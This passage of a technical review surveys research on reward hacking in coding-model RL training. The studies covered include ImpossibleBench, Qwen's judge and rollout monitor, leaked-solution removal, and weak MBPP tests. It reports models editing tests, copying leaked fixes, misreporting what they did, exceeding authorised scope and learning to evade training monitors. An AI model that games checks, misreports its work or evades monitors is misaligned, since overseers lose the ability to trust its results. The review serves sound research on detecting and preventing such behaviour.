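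In one of their experiments, they added a prompt partway through training that strongly forbade exploiting the tests. The shortcut rate dropped, then rose again while the tests still rewarded shortcuts. The life-cycle derivation predicts this kind of recovery, but the experiment used different tasks and did not isolate the cause.

#### Models with a rule against gaming tests

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether training a model in good conduct protects it when it later trains on exploitable tasks. They first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, a set of written rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it for 50 steps on exploitable tasks selected from Yudelson and Ivanov's, with 40 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. For comparison, they trained the original gpt-oss-20b, which had not been trained on the constitution, on the same tasks.

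The researchers used *ImpossibleBench*, which was not part of the training, to measure the effect. They instructed the models to flag contradictory tests and leave them unchanged. On the LiveCodeBench problems, the original model's shortcut rate rose from 3% to 38%. Two models with differently worded constitutions reached 52% and 13%. As a control, the researchers also trained these two models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, where the program restored the tests before grading. Their shortcut rates were then 0.5% and 6.4%.

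The control suggests that the exploitable tasks caused most of the increase. But it had only one run per constitution, and the difference between 52% and 13% is within the variation between repeated runs. Shortcuts on *ImpossibleBench* did not decrease when every training step also included questions that rewarded following the constitution.

The constitution still had some effect outside coding. After the same exploitable training, the models trained on the constitution exploited the scoring about half as often as the original model on a set of mostly written tasks that state how the answer will be scored. Solve rates on ordinary coding tasks were not a consistent sign of the shortcuts. After the exploitable training, they rose on the unaltered LiveCodeBench problems and fell on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks.

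### Rewarding a report that the task is impossible

A developer can also keep impossible tasks and change what earns the reward. If a rollout gets 1 for correctly reporting the contradiction and 0 for passing the tests, training on a group with both outcomes makes honest reports more likely. The same filtering rule is now useful because it keeps tasks on which the model sometimes takes shortcuts and drops tasks on which it always reports the problem.

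In a related test that involved no training, Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt by flagging the task for a human. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced the shortcut rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks needed network access or hardware that the model did not have. In other cases, OpenAI disabled a tool or removed something essential from the request, such as an image.

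OpenAI then measured how often a response misrepresented what the model had done or concluded. In coding tasks, the rate was 17% for GPT-5 and 47% for o3, the previous reasoning model. With broken browsing tools, the rates were 11% and 61%, and for questions about missing images they were 9% and 87%. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a model should decline to answer, GPT-5 declined 53% of the time and o3 44%. The two models differ in many other ways, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the new rewards.

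The training did not carry over to every kind of impossible task. Two months later, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks despite instructions to stop and explain. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a study of agents that cannot complete a task, also found uneven results. GPT-5 failed to report the problem 75% of the time when a file contained incomplete or irrelevant information, but it faked the missing file in at most 5% of cases when a download could not be completed. The study attributes the lower rate to OpenAI's training against deception.

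Such rates also depend on what counts as deception. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that a stricter definition lowered the rate of covert actions in an impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%.

Later OpenAI models have improved unevenly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The test measures only one kind of shortcut, unauthorised actions, and its result does not show what effect rewarding reports of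 impossibility had.

#### The temptation to give up

Rewarding a model for reporting that a task is impossible could teach it to give up on hard but valid tasks. Suppose 10% of the tasks in a training set are impossible and the model cannot tell them from the rest. Reporting every task as impossible would earn an average reward of 0.10. Attempting every task honestly would earn 0.90 times the model's success rate on the valid ones. Giving up earns more if that success rate is below about 11%, as it is on many of the hard problems that developers most want to keep.

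A developer could reduce this incentive by rewarding a report of impossibility only if it identifies the actual contradiction. This is practical with *ImpossibleBench*'s method because whoever alters a test knows which line is wrong. Training on both the original task and its altered version would also help, since a model that reported both as impossible would be rewarded for only one. A developer would still have to separately find the tasks in an ordinary dataset that are impossible by accident.

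## Qwen's coding agents: judging tasks and monitoring how they are passed

Every pass in *ImpossibleBench* is a shortcut by design, but on an ordinary coding task, a legitimate solution and a shortcut produce the same test result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, supplements the tests with a judge that inspects tasks before training and a monitor that inspects how the model passes them.

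### Judging the tasks

The judge is a Qwen model working as an agent. It gets the task statement, the tests, a copy of the code in which it can run commands, and sometimes the original developers' fix. It decides whether the statement is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. Tests can fail the second check by being stricter or more lenient than the statement. The judge rates the test suite as a whole, whereas the audit of SWE-Gym examined individual assertions.

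Some of the faults are obvious from reading the task. One statement is just the words "do-while loop", but the tests also require support for a bitwise operator. Another refers to comments in a private Slack channel. A third is a request for code to delete a dataset, and its test requires an output message with a spelling mistake.

The Qwen team compared the judge with human labels. The version that judged tests best was given the original fix and some worked examples, and took a majority vote of three judgments. It had 100% precision and 83% recall for clear statements, and 76% precision and 87% recall for matching tests. If "matching" is the positive label, as its name suggests, the figures for tests fit a benchmark with 47 matching tasks, of which the judge accepted 41, along with 13 others that it accepted wrongly. About a quarter of the tasks it accepted as having matching tests would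 then still have faulty tests.

When the team sorted another collection of tasks by pass rate, the judge rated a much larger share of the never-solved tasks as low quality than of the others. The paper shows this only in a chart. The result agrees with the SWE-Gym audit, although a judge can mistake a hard task for a faulty one.

Training on tasks that the judge accepted improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team did not compare the judge with a pass-rate filter. Many low-quality tasks were never solved, so part of the gain may have come from not wasting rollouts on them, and simply dropping never-solved tasks would also have avoided that waste.

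### Passes with a copied solution

The Qwen team also ran an automated review of a model's rollouts on its training tasks, checking for seven suspect behaviours. The team had already removed later commits from the projects' histories and blocked network access for tasks that did not need it. In the table, the last column is derived from the other two, and one rollout can count in several rows.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Share of all passes |
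|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | 5% |
| Searching outside sources for the fix | 7.0% | 61.7% | 7% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% | 20% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% | 8% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 26% |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% | 3% |
| Changing the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% | 6% |
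| All rollouts | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |

*The Verification Horizon* takes the below-average pass rates in five of the rows as a sign that the earlier clean-up had reduced the benefit of those shortcuts. The rates may also be low because the model uses shortcuts mainly on tasks it struggles with. If honest attempts at a task pass 10% of the time and attempts that change the tests pass 40% of the time, the shortcut helps a great deal, but its pass rate is still below the overall 60%. Comparing rollouts on the same task would help distinguish the two explanations.

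Rollouts that fitted the code to visible tests passed less often than average but still supplied about a quarter of all passes. Some of these passes may have been legitimate, because the review identified suspect behaviour without establishing that each pass depended on it.

Retrieving a solution is a particular problem for pass-rate filtering because it also works on faulty tasks. An agent that copies the original fix can pass even when the tests require details that are missing from the task statement.

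If honest attempts at a task never pass, but 4.32% of rollouts retrieve a solution and 72.34% of those pass (the average rates in the table), each rollout has about a 3.1% chance of passing. A filter that drops tasks with no pass in eight rollouts would keep this task 22% of the time, or 40% of the time with 16 rollouts. The real effect depends on how retrieval is spread over tasks, and *The Verification Horizon* does not report how many tasks passed only through shortcuts.

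### Monitoring rollouts during training

The monitor checks the record of each rollout, including its commands, network requests and edits, against a list of suspect patterns, such as opening the original pull request or looking up the commit that contains the fix. Rollouts that match receive a penalty. Periodically, a reviewing agent looks through recent rollouts for new kinds of shortcut, and the team adds recurring ones to the list.

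The Qwen team defines a clean pass as an attempt that passes the tests without triggering the monitor. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, clean passes rose from 40.2% of attempts without monitoring to 60.5% with it, while flagged passes fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The overall pass rate was therefore 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the unmonitored model.

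The training curves show the same problem. Late in the unmonitored run, the clean pass rate fell sharply, while the ordinary pass rate could stay high.

The increase in clean passes is hard to interpret because the same monitor determined both the penalty and the count of clean passes. A model that learned to retrieve solutions in a way the monitor missed would have more clean passes too. The unmonitored model's 40.2% may also understate its ability, because a pass does not count as clean when the model copies the fix for a task it could have solved itself. Once it stops copying, the same task can become a clean pass without any improvement in its programming.

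A better comparison would test both models with every known source of solutions removed. The Qwen team did something similar in a separate experiment on building whole projects by cutting off network access during evaluation.

### Screening out flagged rollouts

A developer can exclude a flagged rollout from the update instead of penalising it. *Steering RL Training* compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B, a small model, using programming problems with a deliberate loophole. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but a program could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. After training with no protection, the model exploited the loophole in about 79% of test attempts.

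With a monitor that made no mistakes, penalties kept the shortcut rate near zero, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. The monitor flagged only programs that failed the real tests and passed their own, so correct programs that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, and test replacement became more common. With imperfect monitors, shortcut rates went above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. However, at the same monitor accuracy, penalties reduced ordinary programming performance slightly more than screening did.

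GRPO's advantages help explain the difference. Take a group of eight with one honest pass, two shortcut passes and five failures:

| Treatment of shortcuts | Honest pass | Shortcut pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
| Screened out | 2.24 | No effect | −0.45 |
| Reward set to 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

Screening stops the update from rewarding a shortcut, but only the last treatment makes the shortcut less likely.

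Each setting had only three runs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) later used ten runs per setting and found that realistic monitors gave less protection than the earlier results had suggested. The models often learned to evade the monitors, which is another reason to doubt measuring success with the monitor used in training.

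### Whether shortcuts concentrate on hard items

Models rarely solve hard items legitimately, so a few passes gained through shortcuts can decide whether a filter keeps an item. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied such shortcuts in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles about trains. The model has to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A verifier that checks only the given examples also accepts an answer that lists the eastbound trains by name.

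To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming while a list of the old names fails. Across all the models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones.

About three quarters came from GPT-5 nano, a small model. The table shows its results on 250 puzzles per tier, with one attempt per puzzle. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

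| Difficulty | Solved with a real rule | Passed by a shortcut | Passed the weaker check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Easy | 74% | 15% | 89% |
| Medium | 12% | 59% | 71% |
| Hard | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The hardest puzzles look slightly easier than the medium ones under the weaker check, and easily solvable by the model. The full-size GPT-5 took only four shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, so difficulty alone does not produce shortcuts.

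Helff and colleagues also trained a 7B model twice, once with each verifier. With the weaker verifier, shortcuts emerged about halfway through the 500-step run. With the stricter one, which used renamed trains, the gap between the two rewards stayed near zero. There was only one run per verifier, but the result suggests that a stricter verifier can prevent a shortcut that a pass-rate filter would preserve.

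Other studies have mostly found that models take more shortcuts on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden solutions and exploitable bugs in three games, and most of the five models used them more often as the games got harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) made tasks require more honest work without changing the possible exploits, and all 13 models exploited the harder versions at least as often as the easier ones. *SpecBench* (2026) found more severe exploitation on larger programming tasks.

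*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports lower shortcut rates on difficult LeetCode problems than on HumanEval's easier ones, and suggests that harder problems also make shortcuts harder to carry out. *ImpossibleBench* found a similar pattern. The disagreement may arise because some shortcuts take more effort than others. Some ways of exploiting tests require understanding the code, whereas copying a leaked solution takes about the same effort however hard the task is.

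Pass-rate filters that keep only hard problems may also encourage shortcuts. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training reduced shortcuts, perhaps because the model could earn more rewards by solving problems without shortcuts. That result comes from one small model and one coding environment.

### Removing leaked solutions before training

Leaks can account for a large share of the rewards on hard tasks. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on several kinds of task, including CodeWorld, in which the agent builds features across several files. In one early run, agents used leaked code in 12.3% of CodeWorld rollouts but in 42.8% of the rewarded ones. Most of these tasks were hard for the models, and 2,566 of the 3,122 had no passing rollout in a screening with eight rollouts per task.

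In *MACO-RL*, even one false pass can change how a task is sampled. A task with no passes starts in a pool that receives 20% of the sampling budget. Its first pass moves it permanently to another pool, which receives 60% and favours tasks with low but non-zero pass rates. If a leaked solution produces that first pass and every rollout in a later group fails, the published formula still gives the task about 55 times the weight of one that the model always solves.

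After finding the leaks, the *MACO-RL* developers removed leftover build files, extra copies of the project's code and the history that exposed fixes. They also protected the test files from changes.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a more systematic search. Its developers remove later commits, compiled files and caches that may contain the solution, and they isolate the environments from the network. These measures address cases such as one where an agent, asked to fix a bug in the Python testing tool pytest, installed a newer release to read the fix.

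A separate "hack agent" then searches the environments for remaining exploits. The developers close the ones it finds and rerun it until it finds none that work. In the final training run, confirmed shortcuts stayed below 2% of rollouts. A model may still find an exploit during training that the hack agent did not try, so the developers continue to audit rollouts.

Preparing the environments this way makes the pass rate more reliable. A task that the model passed only because the solution was available will now have no passes, so an ordinary filter will drop it.

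### Counting only unflagged passes

Where leaks remain, a developer could correct the pass rate by counting only passes that the monitor does not flag:

corrected pass rate = unflagged passes / all rollouts

Dynamic sampling would then keep a group only if it had at least one unflagged pass and fewer than G unflagged passes. Suppose honest passes make up a share s of rollouts and shortcut passes a share h. If the monitor flags a share d of the shortcut passes and never flags an honest pass, the expected corrected pass rate is s + (1 − d)h. The next table applies the earlier formula for dynamic sampling to invented tasks, with eight rollouts per group.

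| Task | Honest passes | Shortcut passes | Kept, all passes counted | Kept, perfect monitor | Kept, monitor catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable, rare leak | 0% | 3.1% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| Unsolvable, common shortcut | 0% | 30% | 94% | 0% | 22% |
| Valid but very hard | 2% | 30% | 95% | 15% | 34% |
| Valid, but every rollout passes | 40% | 60% | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| Valid, no shortcut | 40% | 0% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

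The correction removes unsolvable tasks that shortcuts had kept in the batch and brings back tasks that the ordinary filter drops as too easy. In the fourth row, every rollout passes the tests, but only 40% solve the task honestly, so the model can still learn from it.

The very hard valid task is mostly filtered out, because the model seldom solves it and shortcuts had been raising its pass rate. An imperfect monitor keeps this task more often, but in many of the extra groups the reward goes to a shortcut instead of a solution.

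False alarms have the opposite effect. If the monitor flags every rollout that consults the project's history, and the model always consults it on a particular valid task, that task will appear to have a pass rate of zero.

The order of the steps matters too. In *MiMo-V2.6*, a grading agent examines groups in which some rollouts pass the tests and others fail. It sets the reward of confirmed shortcuts to 0 before the program calculates advantages. This can turn a mixed group into one with no passes, but it cannot recover a group like the one in the fourth row of the table, where every rollout passed, because the grader does not examine such groups.

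A developer who wants to discourage shortcuts on unsolvable tasks would have to give a shortcut a lower reward than an ordinary failure. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight takes a shortcut and gets −1, while the other seven fail and get 0. GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of −2.65 and each failure 0.38. A filter that requires at least one unflagged pass would discard this group, along with its signal against the shortcut. The developer could keep the group by filtering on differences in the final reward instead, but the update would also make the seven failed attempts more likely.

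The corrected pass rate still includes wrong patches that the agent wrote without cheating and weak tests accepted, like those in the SWE-Gym audit. Monitoring how an agent obtained its patch would not reveal most of these errors, so finding them requires better tests.

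## MBPP and MBPP+: training on tests that accept wrong programs

Better tests take work to write, and they are worth writing only if rewarding wrong programs harms the model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a separate study from the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang (2026) measured this harm by training the same model with weak tests and with stronger ones. The tasks come from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. EvalPlus had already generated about 105 extra tests per task, known as MBPP+.

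### Two rewards for the same tasks

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks, using groups of eight rollouts. Five runs rewarded rollouts for passing the original tests, and five others rewarded them for passing the extra tests instead. Both sets of runs used the same tasks, random seeds and computing budget, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then tested the models on 292 other tasks from MBPP and HumanEval, scoring every task with extra tests.

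Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main analysis before collecting the data. Under the plan, the weak tests would count as acceptable if they lowered accuracy on the held-out tasks by less than 1.5 points. The models trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, and with 95% confidence the true gap is at most 0.75 points. However, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points.

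Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The gap stayed within the limit for both, although for Llama the MBPP tasks alone were too few to rule out a larger loss. In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues also detected no change in benchmark scores from stricter tests.

The result is less reassuring because the model learned little. Each kind of training raised accuracy by less than three points on the held-out MBPP tasks and less than two on HumanEval, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment rules out a large drop in accuracy, but weak tests could still have reduced the gain from training by a sizeable share.

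### What the weak tests rewarded

About 15% of the rewarded rollouts in the weak-test runs failed the extra tests, but some of these programs were correct. One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string, and EvalPlus took the expected outputs from a reference solution with a bug. The extra tests require 0 for "Aaa", although the right answer is 1. No correct program can pass them, so the task is unsolvable under the stronger tests. Other extra tests used inputs that the task did not allow, or rejected correct programs for being slow.

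Zhang checked all 2,821 of these rollouts under written rules and confirmed that 48% contained wrong code. The uncertainty range is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster in certain tasks. The shares were 45% for DeepSeek and 63% for Llama, whose rollouts received the least thorough check. Confirmed wrong programs earned about 7% of the rewards in the main weak-test runs. The extra tests also reject some correct programs. This may have held back the models trained with those tests and hidden some of the harm done by the weak tests.

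The share of rewards going to false positives barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. It did not grow in 800-step runs with the other two models either, though a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. The errors were ordinary mistakes, unlike the edited tests and special-cased inputs that *ImpossibleBench* measures. To check whether the errors predated training, Zhang sampled programs from the three untrained models on 11 tasks with persistent false positives. Among programs that passed only the weak tests, the typical wrong output was at least as common before training as after on nine of the 11 tasks. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs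 differed from one another, so the models had not settled on a single program that passed the weak tests.

The evidence fits this reading, but the models had little opportunity to learn anything else. The published counts imply about 6,400 rollouts per run, or two groups per step, so each task appeared only about three times. In 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was a false positive, so the update could favour only wrong programs. A model may not learn a loophole that works on a single task from so few of these updates.

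### An audit with two verifiers

Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each task and ran them against both sets of tests. A task's "leakiness" is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If eight programs pass the original tests and six of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 75%.

This score predicted which tasks would later have a high share of false positives among their rewarded rollouts. The rank correlation between the score and that share was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both ranked the tasks identically. For the other two models, it was 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 46% of rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2% on the other 173.

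A pass-rate filter could use the same 16 programs, but with only one verifier it cannot separate correct programs from wrong ones that the tests accept. The table shows the difference for four invented tasks.

| Task | Pass the original tests | Pass both sets | Filter that drops never-solved tasks | Two-verifier audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 of 16 | 8 | Keeps it | Finds no false positives |
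| Original tests too weak | 8 of 16 | 0 | Keeps it | Flags it |
| Extra tests faulty | 8 of 16 | 0 | Keeps it | Flags it by mistake |
| Never solved | 0 of 16 | 0 | Drops it | Has no passes to examine |

The audit therefore covers the items that a pass-rate filter keeps, but not most of those it drops. Someone still has to read the flagged programs to find out which tests are wrong.

Dynamic sampling would not have removed the tasks whose tests accept wrong programs, because it keeps every group with mixed rewards. On tasks where every pass in the audit was false, only 15% of the mixed groups contained a solution that also passed the extra tests, compared with 99% on tasks with no false passes in the audit.

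The audit is less reliable when it clears a task than when it flags one, especially on hard tasks where only one or two of the 16 programs pass. During training, false positives turned up on 74 tasks that the audit had cleared. However, just 18 tasks produced about half of all the false positives.

A developer who already has a better set of tests can train on it. The audit is more useful when the second verifier, such as a person or a strong model, is too slow or expensive to run on every rollout. Zhang tried DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the second verifier, asking it to judge programs without running them. Given one correct program and one confirmed false positive from the small models, it rated the correct one higher about 89% of the time. With programs it had written itself, it did so only 62% of the time. The two sets of programs differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a model may be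 a poor second verifier for its own training data.

### Why random errors may only slow training

A theory of verifier error offers one explanation for the small effect on MBPP. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a verifier by Youden's index:

J = share of correct attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has J = 0. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half of the rollouts are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those and 20% of the wrong ones. Correct rollouts then get an advantage of 0.82 and wrong ones average −0.82, compared with 1 and −1 under a perfect verifier, so the update still favours correct rollouts, but less strongly.

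Rad and colleagues conclude that errors slow training but do not change the final result as long as J is above zero. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse. If the extra tests are treated as ground truth, Zhang's figures imply a J of about 0.8 for the original MBPP tests, well above zero.

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping verdicts at random. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with no flips and by 5.8 points at J = 0.7. At J = 0.3, it rose by 3.2 points when all the errors were false negatives and by 1.8 points when all were false positives. At J = −0.1, accuracy fell almost to zero. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, before the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one, so they are better evidence for the claim about direction than for the claim about the final result.

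Errors in real tests are systematic, not random. A wrong program that passes a weak test once will pass it every time, and GRPO then reinforces it as if it were correct. Rad and colleagues also show that when several kinds of solution are rewarded equally, training on a problem converges on the one that was most common at the start. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 10% of its rollouts and a particular wrong program in 30%, and the tests accept both. By this reasoning, the wrong program would eventually replace the correct one, even if J is high for the dataset as a whole. Three appearances per task are probably too few for that to happen.

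### Plateaus and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied verifier errors that follow a fixed rule. They trained models on decimal addition and subtraction, where a program can check answers exactly, and introduced one fault at a time into the verifier. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
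|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, but systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every rollout passed by about step 50, and the model stopped improving because its groups of rollouts no longer produced a gradient. Dynamic sampling would discard those groups, but it could not replace them with useful ones if almost every problem had the same fault.

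The two keywords had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly. To use the word "python", however, the models wrote code they could not run and made up its output, so training reinforced a method that gave wrong answers.

The share of wrong answers a verifier accepted at the start did not predict how much it harmed the trained model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted approximate answers by allowing errors in only one direction. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with it produced worse models, probably because it rewarded consistent errors in that direction.

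Running an accurate verifier on one step in ten largely repaired the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required running it on every second step. A developer with a slow but reliable second verifier could therefore use it on some training steps as well as in an audit beforehand.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size is unlikely to explain the difference. Zhang's models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the smallest base model in the arithmetic study had 1.7 billion. Egashira and colleagues saw the same plateaus and collapse at 32 billion. But nobody has repeated Zhang's experiment with a model that large, so the harmless result may not hold at that size.

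Zhang's main runs lasted 400 steps and the arithmetic runs 500, but the arithmetic runs produced 128,000 rollouts each, about 20 times as many. This may explain part of the disagreement. The difference is smaller for Zhang's 800-step runs, which produced about 12,800 rollouts each, as many as the arithmetic models needed before nearly every rollout passed.

The type of error seems to matter more. In the arithmetic study, one easy rule worked on every problem, so the model could practise it in every rollout. On MBPP, each weak test accepted particular wrong programs on one task, and a model saw that task in only about 50 rollouts over 800 steps. Some other runs by Egashira and colleagues support this explanation. When the verifier rewarded wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not learn the trick and training was only slightly delayed. Most rules that rewarded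 a certain response length, which is harder to achieve, also caused only a delay.

Training with an accurate verifier also raised the arithmetic models' accuracy far more, by 65 points or more, compared with about two points for the coding model on Zhang's held-out tasks. If each model had made only half its gain, the arithmetic models would have finished over 30 points lower. The coding model would have finished about one point lower and still met Zhang's standard.

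The gain from stronger tests in *Arctic-SWE* suggests that naturally weak tests can still matter in longer coding tasks. Liu and colleagues add that the model trained with the old tests appeared to master more of its training tasks but did worse on new ones.

### Removing problems with weak tests

Some developers remove a problem when its tests accept too many wrong programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for programming-contest problems, which come with many human submissions labelled correct or incorrect. A language model writes programs that generate new test inputs, and the developers take the expected outputs from human solutions that agree with one another. They remove the problem if more than 5% of its incorrect submissions still pass all the tests.

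Unlike a pass-rate filter, this rule does not depend on how often the model solves the problem. But it requires wrong programs, and those written by people may contain different mistakes from the model's. Zhang's audit avoids this problem by using the model's own programs.

Chambon and colleagues examined 257 problems before and after adding tests. The average share of incorrect submissions that passed fell from 8.3% to 2.1%, and the number of problems above the 5% limit fell from 81 to 27. But the share of supposedly correct submissions that passed also fell, from almost 100% to 90%, and on 20 problems it fell by more than 50 percentage points.

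On one problem, the new tests exposed real bugs in submissions labelled correct, so those rejections were justified. On another, the inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time. To reject fewer correct programs, the developers delete the worst new tests and remove a problem if the remaining tests still reject more than a quarter of its correct submissions. These rules and the 5% limit reduced one pool from 3,928 problems to 3,061.

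Chambon and colleagues warn that stricter filtering would favour easy problems. Many programs written for problems with subtle edge cases are nearly correct, so the tests for these problems are more likely to accept wrong ones. Removing all such problems would leave mainly those whose original tests were adequate, and the model would train on fewer difficult cases.

On the problems kept after filtering, adding the new correctness tests to the reward did not improve accuracy on LiveCodeBench. A 7B model scored 42.6% with the added tests and 44.2% without them, and two 32B models also scored one to two points lower with them. Differences of this size could be due to variation between runs. The runs lasted 10,000 steps, so the lack of benefit is not confined to small models or short training. But the filter had already removed the problems on which wrong programs passed most often, where stronger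 tests might have mattered most.
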